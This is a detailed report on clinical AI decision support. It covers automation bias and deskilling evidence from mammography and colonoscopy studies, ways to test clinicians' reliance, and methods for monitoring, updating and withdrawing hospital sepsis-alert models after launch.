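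In 62% of visits to the 16 Kenyan clinics discussed earlier, clinicians left their notes unchanged after receiving advice, according to *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*. But more than half of the harmful recommendations reached the final notes, assuming that no visit had more than one. Clinicians can therefore ignore most advice and still accept harmful recommendations. However, the study had no comparison group of clinicians working without the system, and some clinicians might have chosen the same treatment anyway.

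### Missing what the AI did not flag

A missing alert can mislead clinicians as much as a wrong one. Taib, Partridge and colleagues tested this in *Automation bias in action* with ten NHS breast-screening readers, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, the same 60 with a commercial AI product that marks suspicious areas. A camera tracked their eye movements.

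AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* lists 26 cases in which the AI correctly marked a cancer and 14 in which it missed one. In those 14 cases, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. All readers read the images first without the AI and then with it, so the study cannot separate the AI's effect from other differences between the rounds. But having seen the images before should, if anything, have made the second round easier.

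The AI missed 35% of the cancers in this test because the researchers had chosen many cases that it got wrong. If an AI missed 10% of cancers and readers' sensitivity for those fell by 32 points, as it did here, readers would miss about three more cancers in every 100. A rise of just under four points in their sensitivity for the other 90 would offset this. At the test's error rate, they would need a rise of 17 points.

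MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomized more than 105,000 women to AI-supported reading or the usual reading by two radiologists, suggests that the gains can exceed the losses. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a sensitivity of 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, with the same specificity. Cancers discovered between screening rounds would become more common if readers were overlooking tumors the AI had not marked. They occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, though the results do not exclude a small increase. Readers may still have missed some cancers because the AI did not mark them, even though AI-supported screening found more overall.

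Less experienced clinicians may be at greater risk of over-reliance. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* found that AI assistance led pathologists to miss some cancers and that the youngest were the most vulnerable. A hospital should therefore report results by experience level, since a department's average could hide a serious problem among its trainees.

### Losing skill through long use

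The best-known evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centers in the three months before and the three months after the centers introduced an AI polyp detector. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the launch, the date of an examination determined whether the detector was on.

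In examinations without AI, the adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). After adjustment for patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

The study was observational, and other things changed besides the AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, which freed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795 in the first. Busier endoscopists may have spent less time looking, but the researchers had no data on how long the examinations took. The patients from the waiting lists may also have differed in ways the records did not capture.

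The detection rate in examinations with the AI switched on was 25.3%, also below the 28.4% from before the launch, though that difference could be due to chance. This raises another doubt about whether the endoscopists lost skill, because if they had and the AI had compensated for it, one would expect a rate at least close to the old one. A change in patients or workload could explain why both rates were lower, as could a lapse in attention that affected examinations with and without AI.

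The fall also varied between centers. It was largest at the center with the highest initial detection rate, where the rate dropped 12.1 percentage points from 39.7%. An unusually high rate tends to fall back toward the average even if nothing else changes. Without that center, the overall rate would have fallen from 24.7% to 20.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Excluding the center with the largest fall is bound to make the effect look smaller, but it shows how much the result depends on one site. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, and these adenomas matter most for preventing cancer.

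Later studies have not found the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
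|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first and last periods. But for the experienced endoscopists, the confidence interval includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The inexperienced endoscopists gained well over a year of practice during the study, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven also performed 25 or fewer examinations after the AI was removed.

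Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested endoscopists after the AI had been withdrawn, whereas the Polish endoscopists were still using it on other days. The Polish decline, if the AI caused it, might therefore be temporary. Endoscopists who are used to AI assistance may look less carefully on days without it, then readjust once it is permanently removed.

In Japan, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) compared 4,712 matched patients at a single center over three years. Detection without AI did not decline, although the endoscopists used AI in other examinations throughout. The study's design is closer to the Polish one, but three years of extra practice could again have offset a loss. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the researchers acknowledge that unmeasured differences between patients may have affected their results, and suggest that endoscopists may have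 learned from the AI.

In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found better quality measures among endoscopists who had trained with AI than among those who had trained without it, although trainees might be expected to suffer most from over-reliance. Only six endoscopists took part, so differences in talent or teaching could explain the result.

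The evidence justifies measuring how clinicians perform without AI, but it does not establish that AI causes a lasting loss of skill. Almost all of it comes from colonoscopy, where finding polyps depends on sustained visual attention. The results may not apply to a skill such as recognizing sepsis from a patient's history.

### When clinicians lower a strong model's accuracy

Clinicians can also rely on a system too little. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 doctors worked through complex vignettes with their usual reference sources, and half of them also had GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

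The trial did not establish why. The doctors may have asked the model poor questions, stuck to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions. They also had to seek the advice themselves. Doctors reviewing a finished recommendation might do better or worse.

GPT-4's 92% score on the vignettes does not show that hospitals should remove the doctor. Someone had already selected and written down the relevant facts, which is a large part of a doctor's work with a real patient. The score also measured the quality of written reasoning, so it does not mean that GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis in 92% of cases. Newer models are much stronger, so the result is out of date as a measure of the technology. But overrides may become a bigger problem as models improve, because doctors who override an accurate model can introduce more errors than they correct.

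Over-reliance probably depends partly on how easily a clinician can check the output. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that marks on an image help because the reader can look at the marked spot, while checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. If so, a second review by a tired doctor with no new information may add little. Review is more useful when the doctor has information the model lacks, for example that the patient has stopped taking a drug still listed in the record.

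### Why alert fatigue and over-reliance can coexist

Clinicians learn to dismiss a system that often raises false alarms and to accept one that is usually right. A nurse at the example hospital who dismissed every sepsis alert would be right about 85% of the time, and a doctor who accepted every recommendation from a 95% accurate adviser would be right 95% of the time. Both habits save time and rarely cause visible problems, so the same doctor could close a sepsis alert unread and copy a chatbot's diagnosis a few minutes later.

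Something similar happened in the mammography experiment, with one product and the same ten readers. In cases where the AI marked a harmless area, the readers' median specificity was 39% with AI and 21% without, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). The researchers describe the readers' review of these false marks as quicker and more superficial. The readers were better with AI than without it at dismissing harmless areas it had marked, but worse at finding cancers it had left unmarked.

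Reducing under-reliance on AI can increase over-reliance, and vice versa. A higher alert threshold reduces false alarms, but if staff come to trust the alerts more, they may also be more reassured when none appears. A campaign to make staff take AI seriously could improve the response to sepsis alerts while increasing uncritical use of a language model. Hospitals should measure reliance on each tool separately and avoid general messages about trusting AI more or less.

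### Testing the remedies

A clinician can record her own judgment before seeing the AI's, which gives her something to compare the advice with. The hospital can then count how often advice changed a right answer to a wrong one, and how often it did the opposite. But recording an opinion can also make a clinician less willing to change it. Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested the practice with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who had to record a provisional answer were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong.

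The extra step did not lengthen the task in that study, probably because the radiologists had to examine each image anyway. It would add time where the AI is meant to spare clinicians the first look. If writing down a diagnosis took 30 seconds, a doctor with 20 patients would spend 10 minutes a day on it. A hospital could limit the requirement to decisions where an error would be serious and hard to reverse.

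Showing clinicians how uncertain the model's answers are has the most direct support as a way to limit over-reliance. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained doctors six vignettes with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and put deliberate errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating averaged from three other language models and marked with a red, yellow or green light. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

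The signal can only work if the other models detect the error. They may detect a mistake inserted by researchers more easily than one that all language models tend to make. If they miss a shared mistake, the green light could make doctors more confident in wrong advice. The trial also tested the general accuracy figure and the case-specific light together, so it cannot show which of them helped. Doctors can check the light quickly, but the hospital has to run and validate three more models.

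Confidence scores are less useful for findings the system misses. The mammography product in Taib and colleagues' experiment calculated a suspicion score from 0 to 100 but displayed only areas that scored at least 10. Readers therefore saw no mark prompting them to re-examine a cancer that scored below 10.

There is only weak evidence that explaining an AI model's advice protects against over-reliance. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, 73% of the clinicians' diagnoses were correct. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and 9.1 points with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Advice from a standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 points without explanations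 and 4.4 points with them. Explanations may therefore help a little when the model is right, but they did not reliably help clinicians recognize when it was wrong.

Many explanations of AI recommendations are approximations that separate software produces after the prediction. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that different methods can give contradictory explanations for the same output. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that explanations can sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. Reading explanations for 30 recommendations a day, at 20 seconds each, would also take 10 minutes. Clinicians would probably use that time better checking a short list of facts, such as the latest lactate and blood pressure, than reading a paragraph of fluent reasoning.

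Training also has a mixed record. The doctors in the first Pakistani trial had completed 20 hours of training, but faulty advice still lowered their scores. The trial did not include untrained doctors, who might have done even worse, so the training may still have helped. Giving the same course to 200 doctors at a hospital would take 4,000 working hours.

A shorter session on the errors of the product the hospital uses might be more efficient. The silent trial and the override audits can supply real examples, such as the chatbot in Singapore that gave the wrong date for stopping a diabetes drug. Doctors would answer first, see the advice and then learn whether it was right. They might learn to recognize those errors but become overconfident about others, so the hospital should test them afterwards on errors they have not seen.

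Hospitals can test for over-reliance with seeded cases, in which they know the AI's output is wrong. These cases show directly whether clinicians catch errors. Routine data seldom show this because real errors are rare and often go unnoticed. But clinicians who know they are being tested may check more carefully, and if many of the cases contain errors, they may learn to distrust a good system. A planted error in live care could also harm a patient. Testing clinicians on old cases in a separate session is safer, though less realistic.

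A hospital would need nearly 100 seeded cases to estimate, to within about 10 percentage points, how often one clinician accepts wrong advice. At two minutes each, those cases would take more than three hours. Giving 20 clinicians five cases each and reporting only the department's result is more practical. This estimate will be less precise than one from 100 unrelated decisions, because answers from the same clinician tend to resemble each other. Some clinicians should see the same cases without advice, so that the hospital can distinguish over-reliance from errors caused by the difficulty of the cases.

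Regular practice without AI is a common suggestion for preserving skill, and The Decoder reports that experts called for it after the Polish study. But the endoscopists in that study already had such practice, because the detector was off in 47% of the examinations analyzed after the launch. If the AI did cause the decline, frequent work without AI was not enough to prevent it.

Patients may also be worse off while doctors work without the AI. In *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026) compared US veterans' hospitals randomly selected to receive an AI polyp detector with control hospitals. The adenoma detection rate rose by 4.2 percentage points at the hospitals that received the detector and fell by 0.7 points at the control hospitals. At that difference of 4.9 points, doctors would find adenomas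 in about 49 fewer patients for every 1,000 colonoscopies without the detector.

Short sessions in which clinicians assess stored images or past cases without AI avoid this drawback and still reveal a decline in accuracy, provided the hospital tested the same clinicians before launch. For a procedure such as colonoscopy, which stored images cannot fully reproduce, the hospital can use examinations done while the AI is down for maintenance, though it may take a long time to collect enough of them. If unaided accuracy falls, regular practice without AI is worth trying, with a repeat test to see whether it helps.

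## Monitoring the model after launch and changing or withdrawing it

A model that passed its local tests can become less accurate when patients, equipment or clinical practice change, a problem evaluators call drift. The hospital therefore needs to keep measuring the model's accuracy for as long as it is in use. But once clinicians act on the model's alerts, they change the outcomes that analysts use to judge it, which makes the results harder to interpret.

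### The monitoring routine

Keyes, Callahan and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*, describe the framework that Stanford Health Care uses. Staff check whether each system runs without errors, whether its output stays accurate, and whether it still benefits patients and clinicians. Every monitoring plan states what to measure, when to review it, who must act and what that person should do. For a sepsis alert, a plan might look like this (the limits are illustrations):

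| What to track | How often | Example of a limit | Who investigates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed calculations and blank inputs | Daily | Blanks 5 percentage points above the rate in the silent trial | IT specialist |
| Distribution of scores | Weekly | Share of scores above the threshold outside its usual range | Data analyst |
| Alerts per 100 patients and per shift | Weekly | More than the responding team can assess | Data analyst and lead nurse |
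| Response to true alerts | Monthly | Share followed by action within an hour down 10 points | Clinical lead |
| Sensitivity, PPV and calibration, by unit and patient group | Quarterly | Confidence interval entirely below the minimum set at launch | Data analyst |
| Time to antibiotics, intensive care transfers and deaths | Quarterly | Worse than forecast from earlier trends | Clinical lead |

As in the silent trial, the hospital should set the limits in advance and check that they are strict enough to be useful. In *Ensuring fair, safe, and interpretable artificial intelligence-based prediction tools*, a model for cancer patients could stay in use if its AUROC fell by no more than 0.10 and the results for each demographic group stayed within 20% of the others. Under those limits, a sepsis model could stay in use after its AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.75, or with an AUROC of 0.90 for one group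 and 0.72 for another.

Chang and colleagues report that 74% of US hospitals with predictive AI held several parties accountable for evaluating it in 2024, and about a quarter named four. Several reviewers may catch more problems, but each may also assume that another is monitoring the model. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) describes organizations that give each model a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional. The Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) recommends a named steward and a fixed order of escalation: pause the model, then recalibrate it, then retire it. Hospitals also need someone on duty at all hours who can pause a model's alerts without waiting for a committee.

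### Control charts and late outcomes

A control chart plots a measure over time with upper and lower limits for its normal variation. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) recommends using these charts to separate ordinary fluctuation from a real change in the system. Hospitals already use them for other quality checks.

The example hospital, with 20,000 encounters a year, gets about 54 sepsis alerts a week. If alerts arrived independently, the standard deviation would be about 7, and limits set three standard deviations either side of the average would be 32 and 76 alerts. In practice alerts cluster, so analysts should base the limits on the variation in past weeks. They should also adjust the limits for the season, because otherwise the usual winter change in alerts will be mistaken for a fault.

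This kind of chart is slow to detect small changes. If the average rose by 20%, to 65 alerts a week, the count would take about 12 weeks on average to exceed 76. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small excesses instead. Each week, the analyst subtracts 59.5 (halfway between 54 and 65) from the number of alerts and adds the result to a running total that cannot fall below zero. If the alarm were set at 25, this chart would detect the same rise in about five weeks. Either chart would rarely raise a false alarm if the average stayed at 54.

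Wider limits mean fewer false alarms but slower detection. Each additional chart also adds false alarms. Twenty charts updated weekly, with limits of three standard deviations, would produce about three false alarms a year in total, which a small team can investigate. Limits of two standard deviations would produce nearly one a week.

Accuracy takes longer to check than alert counts, because analysts must wait for outcomes and then for enough cases. The example hospital has about 55 sepsis cases a month. If the model's true sensitivity were 62%, measured sensitivity would vary by chance by about 13 percentage points either way each month, and by about 7 each quarter. For a patient group with a tenth of the cases, even the quarterly figure would vary by about 23 points either way, so the hospital would need a year or more of data to judge the model's sensitivity in that group.

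Feng and colleagues suggest using an earlier outcome as a warning sign. For example, a hospital could check how well a model of 30-day survival predicts survival to day 5. Hospitals can monitor inputs without waiting for any outcome, so a chart of missing lactate values can reveal a broken data feed within a day. But a change in the inputs does not always make a model less accurate. A stable AUROC can also hide a problem. El Arab and colleagues cite one study in which calibration worsened while the model's ranking of patients, which AUROC measures, stayed fairly stable.

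When an AI model reads medical images, a hospital can estimate its errors before anyone confirms the diagnosis. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI describes a monitoring system that flags predictions about brain bleeds when confidence in them is low. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes using a language model to help produce substitute labels for checking an image-reading model, with people inspecting the discrepancies. Both methods give faster feedback, but the hospital then has to check the monitoring system as well.

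### The surge in sepsis alerts in 2020

The first wave of COVID-19 is the best-known case of a sepsis alert failing after launch. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts that version 1 of Epic's model generated at a threshold of 6, with at most one per patient per day. The weeks below are relative to each hospital's first COVID-19 case:

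| | 3 weeks before | 1 week after | 2 weeks after | 3 weeks after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 8,593 | 6,861 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 911 | 1,042 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 11% | 15% | 21% |

The number of alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. Hospitals had canceled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. But this change in patients explains only part of the rise in the share of patients with alerts. Even if none of the absent patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts would have come from 14% of the remaining patients, rather than the actual 21%.

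One week after the first case, the total number of alerts was still within its earlier range, but the share of patients with an alert had already begun to rise. A hospital that tracked only the total would have noticed the change later.

The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses reported getting too many. The study did not measure accuracy, so the extra alerts may have been as accurate as the earlier ones. The hospital still had good reason to pause them, because nurses had no time for the extra assessments and the usual response to a sepsis alert assumes a bacterial infection, whereas COVID-19 is viral.

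### Why a working model can look worse

Suppose that 100 patients are going to develop sepsis and the model flags 62 of them. Clinicians respond quickly and prevent 25 of those cases. The other figures in this example use the 3.3% prevalence and 87.6% specificity that Tuttle and colleagues measured:

| Among 3,030 patients | Without treatment prompted by alerts | As recorded after launch |
|---|---:|---:|
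| Sepsis cases | 100 | 75 |
| Cases flagged | 62 | 37 |
| Cases missed | 38 | 38 |
| False alerts | 363 | 388 |
| Sensitivity | 62% | 49% |
| PPV | 14.6% | 8.7% |

The model is as accurate as before, but the 25 cases that clinicians prevented appear in the record as false alarms. The example assumes that clinicians respond very effectively. If they prevented 6 cases instead of 25, recorded sensitivity would be 60%, a drop too small for most hospitals to notice.

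Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, use the term "confounding medical interventions" for treatments that prevent the outcome a model predicted. Using a published model and real patient records, they simulated clinicians treating more of the flagged patients and preventing some of the bad outcomes. The AUROC fell substantially although the model had not changed. In a separate simulation, a 16-percentage-point rise in the share of patients treated made sensitivity look about 40% lower than it was, and PPV about 65% lower. A hospital that accepted such figures without accounting for treatment might abandon a useful model.

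This problem does not affect the negative predictive value as long as alerts are the model's only influence on care. In the example it is 98.5% in both columns, because nobody treated the unflagged patients differently. Changes in a value so close to 100% are hard to see, so the hospital should chart missed cases per 1,000 unflagged patients instead. If the model's true sensitivity fell from 62% to 50%, this figure would rise from about 15 to 19. It would also rise if sepsis became more common, or if staff became less watchful with patients who had no alert, so the hospital should investigate a rise before concluding that the model has drifted.

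### How an alert can make itself look right

The opposite bias arises when an alert prompts the culture and antibiotics that count toward a Sepsis-3 diagnosis. Suppose that in the same example, 20 flagged patients have organ failure from another cause and receive a culture and antibiotics only because of the alert. They would count as sepsis cases, and if treatment had prevented no cases, recorded sensitivity would rise to 68% and PPV to 19%.

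If both biases occur together, the record contains 95 cases, 57 of them flagged, for a sensitivity of 60%. The sepsis rate falls only from 3.3% to 3.1%. Both figures look reassuringly stable even though 25 cases have been prevented and 20 diagnoses are mistaken.

A model's accuracy can even stay high because the model harms patients. If a model predicts that an intensive care patient will almost certainly die, her doctors may limit treatment as a result. If she then dies, the prediction looks correct, even if full treatment would have saved her. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows mathematically that models can cause such harm while still ranking patients well by risk, and that a lower AUROC after launch can be a sign that a model is helping patients. According to *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, the main reporting guideline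 for prediction models, TRIPOD+AI, does not require researchers to explain how treatment prompted by a model could affect its later performance, so published reports may not mention the risk.

### Measuring accuracy while clinicians act on alerts

A hospital has several ways to estimate how well the model would have predicted outcomes if nobody had acted on it:

| Method | Cost to patients or staff | Statistical weakness |
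|---|---|---|
| Hide alerts for a random share of patients | Those patients lose a warning that might help them | Few cases, so wide confidence intervals |
| Switch the alert off for a few weeks | All patients lose it, and staff may have come to rely on it | Seasons and other changes distort the comparison |
| Compare with units that have no alert | Patients in those units go without | Patients differ, and staff who work in both carry habits across |
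| Review charts | Clinicians' time | Reviewers cannot know what would have happened without treatment |
| Estimate the effect of treatment statistically | Specialists' time | The result depends on untestable assumptions |

Feng and colleagues acknowledge that random withholding gives the least biased estimate, but say its ethics need examination. If the example hospital hid alerts for 10% of patients for a year, 66 of those patients would develop sepsis, and the estimated sensitivity would still be uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way. Visible alerts would have prevented sepsis in 16 or 17 of these 66 patients if alerts prevent 25 in every 100 cases, or in about 4 if they prevent 6 in every 100.

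Withholding an alert from some patients in a randomized trial is easiest to justify before anyone knows whether the alert helps, as in the MetroHealth trial. It is much harder to justify once staff rely on the alert, because a missing alert may then leave patients worse off than if the hospital had never had one. A hospital that wants randomized evidence should therefore collect it at launch, and again when a major update makes the benefit uncertain.

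Units without the alert can help hospitals separate drift from the effect of treatment. If the model runs silently in those units and its accuracy falls there too, clinicians' responses cannot be the main cause. Hospitals that launch in stages, as Kaiser Permanente did, have such units for a time. Patient outcomes alone are not enough to tell whether the model has drifted. Ansari and colleagues point out that outcomes may fail to improve because clinicians distrust an accurate model or have no effective treatment. Outcomes may also improve for seasonal reasons, they note.

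Chart reviewers, ideally unaware of the alert, can judge whether a "false alarm" patient had an infection that doctors treated early. Missed cases are harder to find through chart review. In the example, only one or two of 100 randomly chosen unflagged patients would have sepsis, so reviewers should concentrate on unflagged patients who went to intensive care or died.

The statistical approach that Ansari and colleagues propose adds back the cases that treatment prevented. With a treatment that works equally well before and after launch, the calculation for a binary outcome such as sepsis is:

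cases prevented = extra patients treated because of alerts × average reduction in their risk

corrected sensitivity = 1 − missed cases / (recorded cases + cases prevented)

If alerts led to treatment for 100 extra patients and lowered each one's risk by an average of 25 percentage points, they prevented 25 cases. The corrected sensitivity is 1 − 38 / (75 + 25), or 62%. This result depends heavily on the estimated effect of treatment. If analysts wrongly estimated that 10 cases were prevented, they would get 55%, and with an estimate of 40, they would get 67%.

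Analysts have to compare treated with untreated patients to estimate the effect of treatment, and the two groups usually differ in how ill they are. If the records leave out some of those differences, the estimate is wrong, and nobody can test for this. Adding treatment to the model as an input can make matters worse, because treated patients tend to be sicker and the model then gives them higher scores.

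The method has worked in simulations, but it assumes one prediction per patient, and Epic's model produces a score every 15 minutes. It also cannot fix a sepsis definition that includes the treatment itself. For now, it is better suited to a single prediction of a clear outcome, such as death after surgery, than to sepsis alerts. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) compared several strategies for monitoring a hospital readmission model. It argues more generally that a monitoring system needs careful design and that users should know how it is expected to perform.

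### When to test the model again

Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024) write in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* that hospitals have long relied on user complaints to discover failing models. Complaints can reveal problems that accuracy figures miss, such as an alert that no longer fits the ward's routine. But although nurses will notice too many alerts, they may never realize that the model failed to flag a septic patient. Davis and colleagues recommend supplementing complaints with automatic monitoring and a team that watches for planned changes.

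Hellmeier and colleagues propose three triggers for a new local test: a fixed schedule, a specific event, or a warning from continuous monitoring. The scheduled tests can be frequent at first and become rarer if the results stay stable. Events need different checks:

| Event | What could go wrong | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| New model version from the vendor | Different scores for the same patients | Accuracy on recent records, then a silent run |
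| EHR update or new diagnosis codes | An input stops arriving or changes meaning | Every input, and old and new scores for the same patients |
| New laboratory method | Results shift up or down | Both methods on the same samples, and the effect on scores |
| New scanner or image settings | More false marks | Results by device |
| New treatment guideline | Clinicians act earlier or treat different patients | Warning time and accuracy on patients treated since the change |
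| New ward, hospital or patient group | The model has no evidence for these patients | A separate local validation |

El Arab and colleagues cite two studies that show these dangers in practice. One linked harmful shifts in a model's data to changed laboratory tests, among other causes. In the other, an image-reading model's false positives varied with the scanner manufacturer. The hospital can prepare by keeping a list of every input each model uses. Then, when the laboratory announces a new lactate analyzer, someone can look up which models it affects before the switch.

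### Introducing an update

The smallest change that solves the problem is usually the safest. Feng and colleagues note that simple updates such as recalibration often work well because medical data accumulate slowly, while retraining the whole model can make it fit chance patterns. A model retrained only on recent data may also lose what it learned from earlier patients.

Retraining on data from after launch can also make the model worse. In the earlier example, clinicians prevented sepsis in 25 patients, and the record lists those patients as free of sepsis. A new version trained on that record would learn that similar patients are at low risk and might stop flagging them. The effect would be stronger if the alert had helped more patients. Developers can reduce the problem by training on data from before launch or from patients whose alerts were hidden.

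A hospital can introduce a new version in stages:

1. Test it on recent patients, using the same outcome definition and cut-off times as for the old version.
2. Run it silently alongside the old version, and list the patients on whom they disagree.
3. Choose a new alert threshold. The same score can mean something different in the new version.
4. Tell staff what will change, then launch on a few units before the rest.
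5. Keep the old version running in the background so that staff can switch back quickly.

The four health systems that Wong, Currey and colleagues studied kept version 1 of Epic's model running after they launched version 2. But comparing the two versions' accuracy is less fair once clinicians can see only one of them. Successful treatment after a visible alert counts against the new version, and any sepsis diagnosis that the alert helps create counts in its favor. The silent run in step 2 gives a fairer comparison because clinicians do not see the new version's output, but they still act on the old version's alerts. The hospital should therefore pay most attention to patients whom only one version flags.

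The purchase contract should state who monitors and updates the model. Feng and colleagues think the most likely arrangement is for the hospital to make local adjustments and the vendor to make larger updates using data from many sites. They warn that a vendor that monitors its own product has a conflict of interest. The hospital should therefore choose the measures and run the final test itself, or pay someone independent to do so.

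### Withdrawing an alert

*Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (2021) calls for a plan to remove a failing system safely. It also suggests "sunset" clauses, under which permission to use a system expires unless it passes a new validation. An expiry date would suit many hospital models because a committee must then justify keeping the alert. Without an expiry date, a mediocre alert may run for years because nobody has a strong reason to turn it off. El Arab and colleagues found little evidence on how hospitals retire models in practice, so the advice below relies more on reasoning than on studies.

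A hospital should pause a model immediately if it has a dangerous fault, such as reading another patient's laboratory results, but has time to plan if the model's performance is declining slowly. In either case, it has to replace what the alert did. At the example hospital, about eight true alerts a week would stop arriving. Nurses may have given up an older sepsis checklist when the model was introduced, and newer staff may never have used one. The hospital should keep a simple backup ready, such as a rule based on pulse, breathing rate, temperature and blood pressure, and practice switching to it.

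Staff also need a clear message that the alert is off. Otherwise they may take the absence of an alert as a sign that a patient is safe. Someone has to find and change the protocols, order sets and job descriptions that refer to the alert.

For a planned withdrawal, the hospital can switch the alert off in one group of units at a time and track intensive care transfers, deaths and the time to antibiotics. It can keep calculating scores silently to see which patients the alert would have flagged. If care gets worse in the first units, the alert was probably helping more than expected from its accuracy figures, and the hospital should reconsider the withdrawal.

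### Monitoring software and staff time

Software can reduce the routine work. Epic released a free, open-source tool called Seismometer in May 2024. Axios' *Epic releases first open-source tool to test, monitor AI models* (2024) reports that it automates data collection and mapping, which Epic considers the most time-consuming part of validation. Michigan Medicine, an early user, validated its sepsis model with Seismometer, according to Gamble's *Epic's Open-Source Tool Designed to Help Evaluate AI Models* (2025).

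According to Epic's *User Guide*, the tool checks inputs for quality problems and charts sensitivity, positive predictive value, calibration and warning time, overall and by patient group. It can also plot outcomes next to the actions the model was meant to prompt. The hospital must supply the predictions and outcomes, define the target and choose which groups to compare. A poor sepsis definition will produce poor charts. Treatment prompted by alerts also distorts the charts, as it does any comparison of predictions with recorded outcomes.

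Even the standard charts need careful reading. On a calibration plot with observed rates on the vertical axis and predicted risks on the horizontal axis, points above the diagonal mean the model predicts too few cases. The guide describes this plot but says such points mean the model predicts too many. The fairness check also needs local judgment, because under the guide's example tolerance of 25%, a group with a sensitivity of 48% would pass when the reference group's sensitivity is 60%.

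Hospitals can't count on the manufacturer to have planned for monitoring after launch. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after launch. They describe current monitoring as often manual, sporadic and reactive. In the 2024 survey that Chang and colleagues analyzed, 18% of hospitals with predictive AI did not know whether anyone evaluated their models after launch.

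A lack of staff and money probably limits monitoring. IHI says that most health systems do not yet have enough of either for comprehensive monitoring, and that measuring effects on deaths or readmissions is especially demanding. As a rough estimate, monitoring one sepsis alert would take about 230 hours a year: two hours of checks a week, 20 chart reviews a month at 15 minutes each, and two working days of accuracy analysis every quarter. Ten such models would need more than one full-time employee, not counting the time to investigate problems or test updates.

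A small hospital can start with the checks that take the least work, which are tracking blank inputs and alerts per 100 patients and comparing scores before and after every software change. It could share the accuracy analysis with other hospitals, as with local validation. If it does not have the staff for these basic checks, it should not run the alert.
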